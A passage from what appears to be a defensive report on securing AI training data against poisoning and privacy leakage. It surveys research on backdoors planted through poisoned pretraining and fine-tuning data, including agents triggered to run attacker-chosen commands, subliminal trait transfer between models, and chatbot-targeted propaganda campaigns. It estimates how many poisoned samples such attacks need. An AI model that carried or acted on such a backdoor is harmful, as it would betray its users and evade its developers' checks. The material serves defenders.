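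- FaceScrub and PubFig, another collection of faces, already had hashes at the time of the study, although PubFig's maintainers had added theirs only in a later version. Only one of the six most popular download scripts for each dataset could verify them.

That evidence dates from 2024 at the latest, so a buyer should check the current release and the downloader's settings. Reviewers of the paper objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked them, and that maintainers had a reason to omit them or make them optional, because many users prefer an accurate model to a secure one.

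The date of a hash also matters, because a match does not show that the data was clean when it was hashed. If a maintainer adds hashes three years after listing the pictures, and an attacker bought one of the domains and replaced its picture in the second year, the attacker's picture will pass the check.

Carlini and colleagues propose two changes to the timing of Wikipedia snapshots. The archiving software could visit articles in random order, so an attacker would have to keep an edit in place for much longer. Moderators took 2.5 hours on average to detect vandalism, so if the archiving took 24 hours, about 90 per cent of articles (1 − 2.5/24) would be safe from a single malicious edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each snapshot for a day and apply trusted moderators' reversions before releasing it. Moderators catch about 50 per cent of bad edits within five minutes and 90 per cent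 within a day, so the delay would cut vandalism to a fifth of what remains after five minutes.

Neither change loses any articles, though a delayed snapshot is a day out of date. Both depend on someone noticing the bad edit, so they give less protection to editions with few moderators and none against a plausible falsehood that nobody reverts. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the problem, but Carlini and colleagues do not report any change to the schedule. An intake team can itself wait a few days and then check the snapshot against the public edit history.

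A team using a general web crawl can keep its own fixed snapshot so that the data doesn't change after download, but it still has to screen the content.

### Suppliers and contractors

An organisation that buys data at least knows who is responsible for it. Sherman (2025), in *Securing data in the AI supply chain*, urges buyers to "Know Your Supplier", a phrase that echoes banks' customer checks. He argues that ordinary security practice handles many risks to AI data well, but that access controls and encryption are the wrong tools against poisoning. They keep outsiders away from stored data, but a poisoned sample can arrive in an authorised delivery.

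Due diligence starts with who owns the supplier and where it gets its data. The hospital should also ask which subcontractors handle the notes, how the broker checks its contributors, and whether it has had a breach. The joint guidance partly supports this approach. According to a summary by the law firm Alston & Bird (2025), buyers should have a data acquisition policy that covers all third-party datasets, and should require vendors to verify the integrity and lawful sourcing of their data.

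The contract can turn the answers into duties. Useful terms would require the broker to:

- deliver the provenance record with every batch and keep the underlying evidence for as long as the hospital uses the model
- give notice before it changes a source or subcontractor
- disclose any data that a model wrote, translated, labelled or selected
- report suspected contamination within a fixed number of days and help to trace it
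- allow an audit

A warranty that the notes are clean is less useful than these. With a warranty, the hospital may get compensation after an attack, if the broker can pay, but the warranty does not help anyone find a poisoned note.

The group can limit how much any one contractor contributes. A cap of 5 per cent of the 3,000 example summaries would limit each writer to 150. The cap only works if the group has confirmed the writers' identities, because one person with four accounts could supply 600. Even 150 examples might be enough for a backdoor, so the cap is more useful for limiting and tracing damage than for preventing an attack. The Coalition for Secure AI warns that people who clean and label data may introduce errors by accident or on purpose, so the second clinician who reads the summaries should work separately from the writers.

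Buyers can also inspect an acceptance sample, a random selection of records, before they pay. The hospital should draw the sample itself, because a dishonest broker could pick good notes. If a share p of the notes is bad, the chance that a sample of n contains at least one bad note is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Acceptance sampling can catch a careless supplier, but it is less likely to catch a saboteur who plants only a few notes. If 1 per cent of the 200,000 purchased notes are garbled, a sample of 300 has a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. If an attacker has planted 200 notes, or 0.1 per cent, the chance falls to 26 per cent, and the clinician still has to recognise the note as poisoned. The hospital would need to read about 3,000 notes to raise the chance back to 95 per cent.

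### Data written by other models

A contractor in a hurry may paste a chatbot's answer into the training data. Some teams generate data deliberately, because it is cheap or because real records are too sensitive to use. In either case, the new model may pick up traits of the model that wrote the text, even if the text appears unrelated to those traits.

Cloud and colleagues first demonstrated this, called subliminal learning, in 2025. The experiment uses a "teacher" and a "student" that start as copies of the same model. In a typical version, researchers instruct the teacher to love cats and then ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They filter out any visible reference to the trait and fine-tune the student on what remains. The student then names cats more often when asked about its favourite animal. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) repeats the procedure on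 two small open models, with 10,000 training samples and 50 test questions.

A clinician who read those samples would see only numbers. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026), the trait passes through weak statistical patterns in the output, so a reviewer has no suspicious sentence to find.

Using a generator from a different model family should reduce the risk. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) explains that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model. But it also cites later work by Draganov and colleagues, in which traits passed between different models when the teacher had answered a broad range of queries. The paper also describes a method in which the teacher only scores existing samples, and the developer trains the student on those that agree with the teacher's preferences.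 An organisation that uses a model to pick the best human-written examples could therefore also be passing on that model's traits.

Testing the student for the trait can give false reassurance. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), researchers trained 56 students on numbers alone and then examined how they represented images. In 53 of them, these representations had moved closer to the teacher's trait, to a similar degree whether the teacher loved or hated the thing. The students' written answers, however, differed widely. When the teacher loved crimson, its students named it as their favourite colour 65 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent when the teacher hated it. A tester who asked only about favourite colours would conclude that the second group had learned almost nothing. Zhao and Zhong add that students sometimes develop a preference for something merely similar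 to the teacher's trait, so even a tester who knows the trait may ask about the wrong thing.

The traits in these experiments are mostly harmless preferences that researchers planted on purpose, so the results do not establish how often damaging traits spread through commercial synthetic data. However, the experiments show that inspecting the text cannot rule out such spread, so the provenance record needs to identify the model that generated the data.

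Besides the model's name, the record should give the exact version, the base model, any fine-tuning, the instructions and the queries, and it should list any models that scored or filtered the data. The instructions matter because the trait in the cat experiment came entirely from them, so the same model with different instructions would have produced different data. With these details, a team can avoid training a model on the output of closely related models. If a generator later turns out to be compromised, the team can also find every dataset it helped produce.

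### What observed campaigns have shown

Some people are already publishing material to influence AI systems. Reports about them often mix up three claims: that someone published the material, that a chatbot retrieved it, and that it changed a trained model.

Many chatbots search the web while they answer, so they can repeat a page that was never in their training data. A citation shows only that the chatbot retrieved the page. To show that the material changed the model itself, researchers would need to find the effect with web search switched off. Ideally, they would also compare the model with one trained without the material.

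Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a writer who published a made-up ranking of hot-dog-eating journalists on his own website. Chatbots repeated it less than 24 hours later. Despite the title, this speed suggests that the chatbots retrieved the page rather than learned it in training, because developers do not normally retrain and release a large model overnight.

The best-documented campaign is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media and other pro-Kremlin sources. The network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, according to the Alliance for Securing Democracy's *Russia exploits AI training data to spread propaganda via chatbots*. The Decoder reported that one of its sites had fewer than 1,000 visitors a day, which suggests that human readers may not be the main audience. The research group that coined the term "LLM grooming"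 for this tactic described influence over chatbots only as the network's "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*.

There is also evidence that chatbots retrieve the network's content, though studies disagree about how often. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots in early 2025 on 15 false stories the network had spread, and they repeated its narratives about a third of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov and colleagues, 2025) reports a much lower rate from 13 prompts put to four chatbots. Only 5 per cent of answers repeated disinformation and 8 per cent referred to Kremlin-linked disinformation sites, as quoted by UTS (2025), an Australian university. The paper found little evidence of grooming and suggests that chatbots may turn to such sites because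 of "data voids", topics with little credible coverage.

The lower figure is easier to check because Alyukov and colleagues published their method and ran each prompt four times on separate computers. Riddle Russia points out that NewsGuard has not fully disclosed its approach. The study by Alyukov and colleagues was small too. The choice of questions probably explains part of the gap, because a chatbot is more likely to repeat a false story if almost nobody else has written about it.

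None of these tests shows that the articles changed a trained model. The Alliance for Securing Democracy states that the content enters the training data of major chatbots, but NewsGuard, as quoted in Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), refers to "retrieved data". The difference matters to defenders because an operator can remove a website from a chatbot's search results the same day, but a developer has to keep it out of the corpus before training.

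Blocking the network's 150 sites would help with both but would not be enough. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found links to them in Wikipedia articles and in Community Notes, the user-written corrections on X. An intake team that checks only the domain would let through a claim that reaches the corpus through Wikipedia, because Wikipedia is a trusted source.

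Poison Fountain launched in January 2026. Its organisers openly want AI companies' crawlers to collect poisoned data that damages the companies' models, Futurism reported. A source told The Register, a technology news site, that the people behind the project work for major US AI companies, but nobody appears to have confirmed this. There is no public evidence that the project has changed a trained model, and its text would first have to get through developers' filters.

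Artists can defend their pictures before posting them with tools such as Glaze and Nightshade, both from the University of Chicago, which make small changes to the pixels. Glaze is meant to stop a model from learning the artist's style, and Nightshade to teach it false associations. The Coalition for Secure AI lists this kind of poisoning as a defence used by people who do not want AI systems to train on their copyrighted work. The tools' developers have reported effects on models in their own experiments, but it is not publicly known whether altered pictures have changed any commercial image generator.

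An intake team can avoid most of this risk at the second step. Artists who alter pictures to keep them out of training have usually objected to that use, so a developer that honours such objections would exclude the altered pictures without having to detect them.

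## Cleaning and transforming data

Data that has passed the intake checks still needs cleaning before training. The hospital group's web crawl arrives as page code full of menus and spam, and its purchased notes still contain patients' names. Software has to extract the text, filter it, remove duplicates and mask personal details. Some teams then have a language model rewrite what is left.

Developers built most of these steps to improve models or make training cheaper. Only masking is meant as a protection, and it protects the patients rather than the model. The other steps can still weaken an attack by accident, and all of them damage some good data.

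### Text extraction

Many websites display material that their owners did not write, so the text that extraction software keeps from a page determines which outsiders can contribute to the corpus. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) examined two kinds of such material, adverts and readers' comments.

Adverts almost never reach a training set. Researchers examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that supplies most of the text in several open training sets. The archive saves a page's code without running its scripts, so 92.9 per cent of the slots were empty placeholders and none held a text advert. When they loaded 10,000 pages with the scripts running, most adverts appeared inside separate frames that text extraction cannot read.

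Comments are usually part of the page's own code. In simulated tests, extraction kept 71.9 per cent of the comments that researchers had planted in place of genuine ones, so it presumably discards genuine comments at about the same rate as planted ones.

Extraction offers little protection against inversion. A phone number in a footer may disappear, but one in the main text stays.

### Rules, language filters and quality classifiers

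Rule-based filters remove pages that are too short, too repetitive or too full of symbols, and pages from blocked addresses. A language filter keeps pages in the languages the developer wants. A quality classifier, which is a small model, scores the remaining pages, often by how closely they resemble Wikipedia or educational text. The developer discards pages that score below a threshold.

These filters also remove good material. A ward protocol full of abbreviations and doses, for example, could fail a rule about symbols. Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, warn that common cleaning techniques can leave English speakers who publish in established forums over-represented. The filters do little to prevent data inversion, because a well-written page about a named patient can pass them all.

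Quality classifiers are also unreliable at detecting poisoned text, because false text can be well written. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) ran text from Poison Fountain, the project aimed at AI companies' crawlers, through the quality classifier from DCLM, an open pretraining dataset. The classifier rated 42.6 per cent of Poison Fountain's text good enough to keep, compared with 11.2 per cent of real English pages from a raw crawl. A developer who relied on that classifier alone would increase the ratio of poisoned to ordinary pages almost fourfold.

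The same paper also ran published sets of poisoned samples, already known to affect models, through individual filters and complete pipelines. Each set's survival rate differed from that of its clean counterpart by at most 6.4 percentage points. One set used a rare word in reviews as the trigger. Only a perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly, affected this set, lowering its survival rate by 3.4 percentage points. Published pipelines don't include this filter.

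### Following a planted comment through the pipeline

Graf and colleagues combined these stages to estimate how often a planted comment would end up in a training set. They assumed an attacker who could post comments automatically on many websites but had no access to the developer's data and did not know which pages a crawler would visit. To avoid harming real sites, they used saved pages from Common Crawl and replaced existing comments with short questions and answers averaging 37.5 words. They then processed the pages with tools from Dolma 3, a large open pretraining dataset.

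| Stage | Share that passes | Share of all pages still carrying the planted comment |
|---|---|---|
| Page accepts comments | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| Extraction keeps the comment | 71.9% | 2.44% |
| Page passes rule-based filters | 28.8% | 0.70% |
| Page passes the English filter | 40.4% | 0.28% |
| Page passes the quality classifier | 47.1% | 0.13% |
| Deduplication | No effect | 0.13% |

The three filters together pass 0.288 × 0.404 × 0.471 of the pages, or about 0.055. The full estimate is therefore:

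0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or about 0.13 per cent

The paper's introduction gives 0.15 per cent, but the measured factors multiply to 0.13.

Halving any one factor halves the result, to about 0.067 per cent. Suppose an attacker wants 250 poisoned documents in the corpus, the number that Souly and colleagues found sufficient for a backdoor. At 0.13 per cent, the attacker would have to try about 186,000 pages, and at half that rate about 372,000. The attacker could reach either number with automated posting. Halving all three factors would raise the number to about 1.5 million.

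Some of these factors are more useful to a defender than others. Software can easily skip pages that have no comment form, so the attacker would post only about 6,300 comments (250 ÷ (0.719 × 0.055)). If fewer websites accepted comments, the attacker would have to search longer, but only stricter extraction or filtering would force the attacker to post more.

Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13 per cent of Common Crawl's documents would outnumber Wikipedia's, which make up 0.067 per cent of Dolma 3. An attacker would have to try every page in the archive to reach that 0.13 per cent.

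The filters discard 94.5 per cent of pages with planted comments and 92.8 per cent of such pages with their original comments. If poisoned and clean pages are removed at nearly the same rate, the corpus shrinks but its proportion of poison hardly changes. The filters score whole pages, so a short comment makes little difference. Rewording the comments over several rounds did not significantly improve their survival.

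The researchers tested how such text affects a model by training models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, on data that included passages favouring one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They then measured how often each model gave a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped.

In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, with 0.1 per cent of training tokens poisoned, this happened 71.5 per cent of the time, 19 points more often than in a clean model. Fine-tuning on clean instructions and answers reduced the difference to 2.6 points. Smaller models kept more of the planted preference. The 65-million-parameter model retained about 40 per cent of its shift, compared with less than 15 per cent in the largest.

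Reducing the amount of poison had surprisingly little effect. With a hundredth as much, the largest model still shifted by 11.2 points before fine-tuning and 2.3 points after it. A filter that caught 99 per cent of the poison would have made almost no difference to the fine-tuned model. However, shifts this small may be partly noise, since there were only 20 test items for each pair of companies. The experiment tested general preferences rather than backdoors, some of which have survived fine-tuning in other research.

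The 0.13 per cent estimate has several weak points. Large AI companies may crawl differently from Common Crawl, and all the filters came from one pipeline. Some websites block automated comments in ways that a saved page does not reveal, and the researchers posted only to their own test sites. The estimate also seems too high for an attacker without accounts. In a separate count in the paper, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems, or 23 per cent, accepted comments from unregistered users. If the same proportion held in the main sample, the estimate would fall to about 0.03 per cent.

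Graf and colleagues propose three changes to the pipeline, without reporting tests of them:

- Extraction software could separate comments from the main text, so that developers can delete them or filter them more strictly.
- Filters could flag pages with open comment forms or give them less weight.
- Developers could compare successive crawls of the same page and treat newly added comments as riskier.

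Website owners could also require accounts, limit how often users post and moderate repetitive comments. WordPress runs on 85 per cent of the pages with comments, so a change to its default settings could protect much of the web.

Separating comments from articles is particularly important for the hospital because its high-tier rule is to keep treatment advice only if several independent sites agree. Unless the software ignores comments, one attacker who posts the same advice on ten sites will look like ten sources.

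### Deduplication

The deduplication tool in that experiment compared whole documents, so two different pages that shared one comment would not count as duplicates. A tool that removes repeated passages might catch identical comments, but an attacker can use a language model to word each one differently.

Deduplication is more useful against inversion, because repetition makes a passage easier to memorise. Lee and colleagues tested two methods on C4, a large collection of web text in which one 61-word sentence appeared more than 61,000 times. The exact method looks for passages of at least 50 tokens that occur more than once and removes the extra copies. The near-duplicate method splits each document into overlapping sequences of five tokens and estimates how many of them two documents share:

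similarity = sequences in both documents ÷ sequences in either document

Comparing every pair in full would take too long, so the software first compares short signatures. A pair with similarity *s* becomes a candidate match with this probability:

1 − (1 − *s*²⁰)⁴⁵⁰

Two documents with a similarity of 0.8 have a 99.5 per cent chance of being selected as a candidate match, but at 0.7 the chance is only 30 per cent. The software then checks each candidate pair by counting the edits needed to turn one document into the other.

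Lee and colleagues trained three models of 1.5 billion parameters and had each write 100,000 texts without a prompt. Passages of 50 tokens or more copied from the training data made up 1.926 per cent of the output from the model trained on the original C4 dataset. That share was 0.189 per cent for the model trained after near-duplicates were removed, and 0.138 per cent for the one trained after exact duplicates were removed. The models trained on deduplicated data were no worse at predicting ordinary text.

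A year later, *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models* (Kandpal et al., 2022) linked duplication to privacy attacks. According to the summary in *Randomized Masked Finetuning* (2025), the more often a sequence appeared in training data, the more often an attacker could extract it.

Later models benefited less from deduplication. *Emergent and Predictable Memorization in Large Language Models* (2023) compared two versions of the open model family Pythia and found that the one trained on deduplicated data memorised only slightly less. It suggests that training on the smaller, deduplicated dataset one and a half times may have offset the benefit. *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023) instead attributes the result to deduplication that was too coarse. Both explanations are plausible, and a team can address both by checking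 for repeated passages within documents and counting every repeat pass through the data as another copy.

Removing exact duplicates misses passages that differ by a few words. In *The mosaic memory of large language models*, Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026) measured how much these near-copies contribute to memorisation. They further trained four small language models on data that included invented 100-token passages and altered copies of each, then used membership inference to measure how well the models had memorised the originals. A copy with 10 tokens replaced contributed 0.60 to 0.65 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy. A copy with half its tokens replaced still contributed 0.13 to 0.19 times as much.

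Near-copies are common in real data. Shilov and colleagues picked 100 sequences that each occurred about 1,000 times in SlimPajama, a training set whose makers had already removed near-identical documents. They estimated that each sequence had roughly 4,000 more copies that differed by at most 14 edits. Removing every shared passage of 50 tokens would still leave thousands of looser copies per sequence. The researchers chose heavily repeated sequences and scanned only 5 per cent of the dataset, so these numbers do not describe typical text. Clinical notes may be more like these sequences than like typical text, because doctors use templates and often copy the previous day's note.

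Paraphrases contributed 0.13 to 0.34 times as much as an exact copy, and seemed to matter mainly where they reused the original words. This may not hold for larger models. *Scale Dependent Data Duplication* (2026) reports that as models become more capable, training on texts with the same meaning but different wording changes the parameters in increasingly similar ways. Removing only copies that share wording may therefore protect a small model better than a large one.

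Lee and colleagues note that deduplication can also delete an attribution and leave the quotation, because the same attribution often appears in many documents. They warn that deduplication is not enough to protect passwords or medical records, since a model can memorise a passage that appears only once in its training data. *FineWeb2* (2025), which describes a multilingual training set, reports that the effect of deduplication on model quality varies by language.

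Some developers deliberately repeat selected documents after removing duplicates. *FineWeb2* and *K2-V2* (2025), a report on an open language model, both describe ways to do this. The number of copies the model finally trains on is what matters for the hospital. A scheme that gives extra weight to pages with many copies on the web could also help an attacker who publishes many copies.

### Removing personal data

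Masking removes a patient's name from the training data, whereas deduplication only makes the name harder for a model to memorise. Detection software searches for names, phone numbers and other identifiers, then deletes them or replaces them with a label.

*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four widely available tools on 1,773 hand-annotated documents. The table gives the share of documents containing a US Social Security number that each tool found. The last column applies that rate to a hypothetical dataset of one million records with two identifiers each.

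| Tool | Recall | Identifiers left among two million |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio (Microsoft, open source) | 97% | 60,000 |
| Google DLP | 93% | 140,000 |
| Amazon Comprehend | 77% | 460,000 |
| Azure language service | 70% | 600,000 |

Even the best tool would miss 3 per cent of two million identifiers, or 60,000. If it missed them at random, about 59,000 of the one million records would still contain at least one. An earlier evaluation treated 95 per cent recall as acceptable for patients' names and Social Security numbers, according to *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised* (2026). At that level of recall, 100,000 identifiers would remain.

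Social Security numbers are fairly easy to detect because they have a fixed format. The annotators had recorded eleven kinds of sensitive information, and seven of these were not supported by any of the four tools. Results can be far worse on other material. In *REDACT* (2026), a multilingual test of personal-data detection, Presidio found only 7 per cent of the most sensitive items, 2 per cent of partial mentions and 7 per cent of disguised ones. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, found 74 and 77 per cent of the most sensitive items, so they still missed about a quarter. The hospital would also have to run such a model on its own computers or have permission to send the notes to an outside company.

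Masking too much is also a problem. *SurrogateShield* (2026) reports that only about half of what Presidio flagged as birth dates were birth dates, because the tool reacts to every date. If the hospital masked all dates, its assistant could not learn to put an admission, an operation and a follow-up appointment in order. *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models* (2026) found that, in medical and legal data, the software left some identifiers in place and masked text that was not personal.

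The hospital should therefore measure recall on a sample of its own notes, separately for each kind of identifier. A tool that catches every phone number but misses most relatives' names could still have high overall recall.

Even perfect masking would not prevent every inversion attack. A rare disease combined with an unusual job can identify a patient whose name has been masked, and membership inference does not require names. Masking helps against poisoning only if the trigger looks like an identifier.

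### Rewriting text with a language model

A language model can also rewrite a passage to remove personal details so that it still reads naturally. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) compared this method with a service that uses specialised detectors, on more than 20,000 sentences containing 108 kinds of personal data. With a single instruction, the language model achieved higher recall and precision than the detectors.

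Developers also rewrite untidy web pages into clear prose. Graf and colleagues tested whether poison survives rewriting. They planted four kinds of material in pages that had passed all the filters, then had GPT-4o-mini, a small commercial model, paraphrase each paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

Rewriting removed almost all of the crude poison. Answers made of random characters survived in 1.2 per cent of documents, and verbatim repeats of earlier instructions in 1.0 per cent. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65.3 per cent, because a faithful paraphrase keeps the meaning. The fourth kind of poison paired a nonsense trigger with an unsafe answer. The trigger survived in only 6.7 per cent of documents, but the content of the answer survived in 70 per cent. Rewriting may therefore break the link between a trigger and the behaviour while leaving harmful text for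 the model to learn from.

Rewriting text should make its original wording harder to extract, since a paraphrase contributes much less to memorisation than an exact copy. However, the facts remain. If a paraphrased note still gives a patient's name and diagnosis, an attacker could learn both without recovering the doctor's exact words.

The rewriting model can introduce errors, such as changing 10 mg to 100 mg or dropping the "no" from "no known allergies". Software can catch some of these errors by comparing the numbers, drug names and negative words in each passage before and after rewriting. Like any other generator of synthetic data, the rewriting model needs its own poisoning rating.

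### Removing hazardous topics

Filtering has worked well for a different purpose, keeping a model ignorant of a dangerous subject. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data of models with 6.9 billion parameters. They tested the models with biology questions that serve as a relatively harmless stand-in for weapons knowledge.

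Their filter has two stages. Software first searches each document for terms from a blocklist and approves those with fewer than two. This step cleared about 92 per cent of pretraining documents using little computing power. A trained classifier can then review the rest and return the harmless ones to the dataset. The whole process took less than 1 per cent of the computing power used for training. In their strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and removed every document the blocklist had flagged.

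The filtered models scored close to chance on the harder form of the test, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also resisted fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing knowledge for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what models protected by other methods could withstand. However, they could still use dangerous information if it was in the prompt.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, obtained stronger results by removing individual tokens instead of whole documents. As a test, they tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving related biology. Their largest token-filtered model, with 1.8 billion parameters, predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. For document filtering, the equivalent fraction was only about one-thirtieth.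 Both methods became more effective as models grew, and even a weak classifier worked when set to remove more text.

*DETER* (2026) combines filtering with a training signal that pushes the model away from medical text. Classifier errors therefore affect both what the developer removes and what the model learns to avoid.

The success of filtering out text about dangerous biology does not carry over to disguised poison. Such text has a characteristic vocabulary, and researchers can collect thousands of examples to build a blocklist or train a classifier, whereas poison can concern any subject. A poisoner can also check the wording against published filters before posting it, while most people who write about viruses are not trying to evade them.

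Missed documents may also do more harm when a filter is meant to stop poisoning than when it is meant to remove dangerous knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge because a model can learn it only from a small part of the corpus. They think it works less well for general tendencies, such as toxicity, which do not depend on particular facts. A planted preference for one company resembles such a tendency, and a backdoor may need only a few hundred samples. A filter that misses 1 per cent of texts on virology may still keep a model from learning the subject, but missing 1 per cent of poisoned texts may leave enough for the attack to work.

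*The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports a test of three anomaly detectors and a language model that judged the quality of each example. The test used a set of mathematics questions with 100 poisoned examples mixed in among 5,040 ordinary ones. Most configurations found none of the poisoned examples, which looked like ordinary, relevant questions and answers.

### Recording lineage

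The provenance record describes the data up to the approved snapshot. The lineage record then lists every transformation between that snapshot and the training set. Without the lineage record, an investigator who finds a poisoned document may be unable to tell whether it came from the supplier or from someone who edited the data later.

The first part of lineage is versioned code. For each step, the group keeps the exact version of the program, settings, word lists, classifier and instructions to any rewriting model. A second person approves each change. If an employee quietly loosens a filter rule, the version history records who made the edit and when.

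The second part is a hash of the output files, which the software computes at the end of each step. The next step checks this hash before it reads the files. Staff can also rerun a step on the same input and compare the results. This is unreliable for language-model rewriting, which can produce different text each time, so the group has to keep the rewritten text itself.

Staff compare a random sample of documents before and after each step to check that the transformation did what its designers intended, which hashes cannot show. The sample should include documents that the step removed, since a faulty rule may delete good guidelines without leaving any trace in the output.

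Counts for each source can reveal changes that a sample would miss. Suppose a new version of the rules passes five million web pages, and the number from one obscure website rises from 40 to 9,000. A random sample of 300 pages would have only a 42 per cent chance of including any of the 9,000. A table of page counts by website would show the jump.

When deduplication software finds a group of near-identical documents, it keeps one and deletes the rest. If an attacker has published a slightly altered copy of a trusted guideline, the software could keep the altered copy and delete the original. Always keeping the copy from the source with the lower poisoning score reduces this risk. *FineWeb2* records the size of each group, and *K2-V2* keeps detailed statistics, but the hospital should also keep a separate record of which documents each group contained. If the broker later withdraws a note,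 staff can then find out whether the same text entered the training set from another source.

An insider who controls both the pipeline and its log could falsify the lineage, so the log belongs in storage where pipeline staff can add entries but not change them. Samples taken before masking contain real patients' details, so the group should restrict access to them as tightly as to the original notes and delete them on the same schedule.

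## Screening data for poisoned samples

Ordinary quality filters let poisoned and clean text through at nearly the same rate, so developers need a detector designed to find poisoned samples. The detector gives each sample a suspicion score, and the developer removes or reviews everything above a threshold. To choose that threshold, the developer needs to know how many poisoned samples can remain in the data before an attack works.

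### How many poisoned samples an attack needs

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Half of the models, covering all four sizes, trained on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for making good use of a fixed computing budget. The largest of these saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The other half, all of the two smaller sizes, trained on half or double that number of tokens per parameter. The researchers mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data, which taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

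The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and failed with 100. The researchers measured success by the increase in perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. An increase of 50 meant visibly broken text, and the increase exceeded 200 in models poisoned with 250 documents.

Those 250 documents made up 0.0035 per cent of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's, yet the largest model was not much harder to attack. Clean data does not dilute the poison in this kind of backdoor attack. The hospital group's risk formula gives each web page a low influence rating on the assumption that it does, so the group should leave influence out of the formula.

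The number of poisoned samples also mattered more than their share in two other experiments. In one, the researchers resumed training a half-trained model with 6.9 billion parameters and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. Further training on clean data slowly weakened this backdoor, and how quickly it did so depended on how the poison had been spread across the training batches. In the other, they fine-tuned a model to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

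These results have limits. Many commercial models are far larger than 13 billion parameters. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and a more useful attack might need more poisoned samples. Most importantly, Souly and colleagues did not give their pretrained models the instruction and safety training that normally precedes release, so they could not tell whether the backdoors would survive it.

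In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a backdoor planted during pretraining survives later training on clean data. They pretrained models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, then used clean data to train them into agents that run commands on a computer. The backdoor was meant to make the agent run a command chosen by the attacker when it encountered a trigger. The researchers counted an attack as successful if it worked at least once in 32 attempts at a test prompt. With 0.1 per cent of the pretraining data poisoned, the largest agent's attack success rate was 92.7 per cent when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path and 10.5 per cent when it was a rare string of characters.

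The attack still worked occasionally when the poison made up 0.0005 per cent of the data. That is about 500,000 tokens, close to the 420,000 in the earlier study's 250 documents. A developer whose corpus was 0.1 per cent poisoned would have to remove 99.5 per cent of the poison just to reach that level. However, each low-dose result comes from a single training run, and the measure favours the attacker by allowing 32 attempts.

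Poisoning a model during fine-tuning can require even fewer poisoned samples. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on 1,000 ordinary examples and 10 poisoned ones. The attack needed no trigger. The models learned to insert something the attacker had chosen, such as a year or a country, whenever they did one kind of task, such as writing a poem. The attack succeeded 38.8 per cent of the time, averaged over 16 versions and all the models. The most effective version succeeded more than 70 per cent of the time in 11 of the 12 models. The inserted item appeared on average in fewer than 0.5 per cent of answers to other tasks, and standard test scores barely changed.

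Some models learned a general rule from those ten examples. In the attack involving years, the poisoned examples contained seven different years, but the models produced 39 on average. A developer who found the examples and searched the model's answers for only those seven years would miss most of the effect.

*PoisonForge* measures attacks and does not test detectors, but it suggests that training settings affect how often poisoning succeeds. The average attack success rate was 4.7 per cent with full fine-tuning, which updates all of a model's parameters, and 43.1 per cent with LoRA, which saves computing resources by training only a small set of added parameters. Sun and colleagues think that updating every parameter dilutes the poison, but they also used a learning rate ten times lower for full fine-tuning, which could explain part of the difference. Training the models to predict the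 instructions as well as the answers cut the average rate from 38.6 to 17.7 per cent.

### When the share matters more than the count

*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that depends on the share of poisoned samples. The attack adapts subliminal learning, in which one model passes a trait to another through text that seems unrelated to the trait. Models fine-tuned on another model's short answers to ordinary questions picked up that model's preference for a particular person, country or religion, even when the two models came from different families.

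A training set with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean samples worked as well as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean. Both were 40 per cent poisoned, which suggests that the number of poisoned samples did not decide the outcome.

The two findings may differ because of the trigger. Clean documents almost never contain it, so they don't teach the model to ignore it. A general preference affects ordinary answers, and many clean samples train the model to answer without that preference. This explanation is untested, and it fits poorly with the experiment by Graf and colleagues on planted company preferences, in which cutting the poison to a hundredth still produced more than half of the shift in the largest model.

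Adding clean data may weaken a planted preference but is unlikely to stop a backdoor with a trigger. A developer who does not know which attack to expect should therefore plan for both.

### How detectors find suspicious samples

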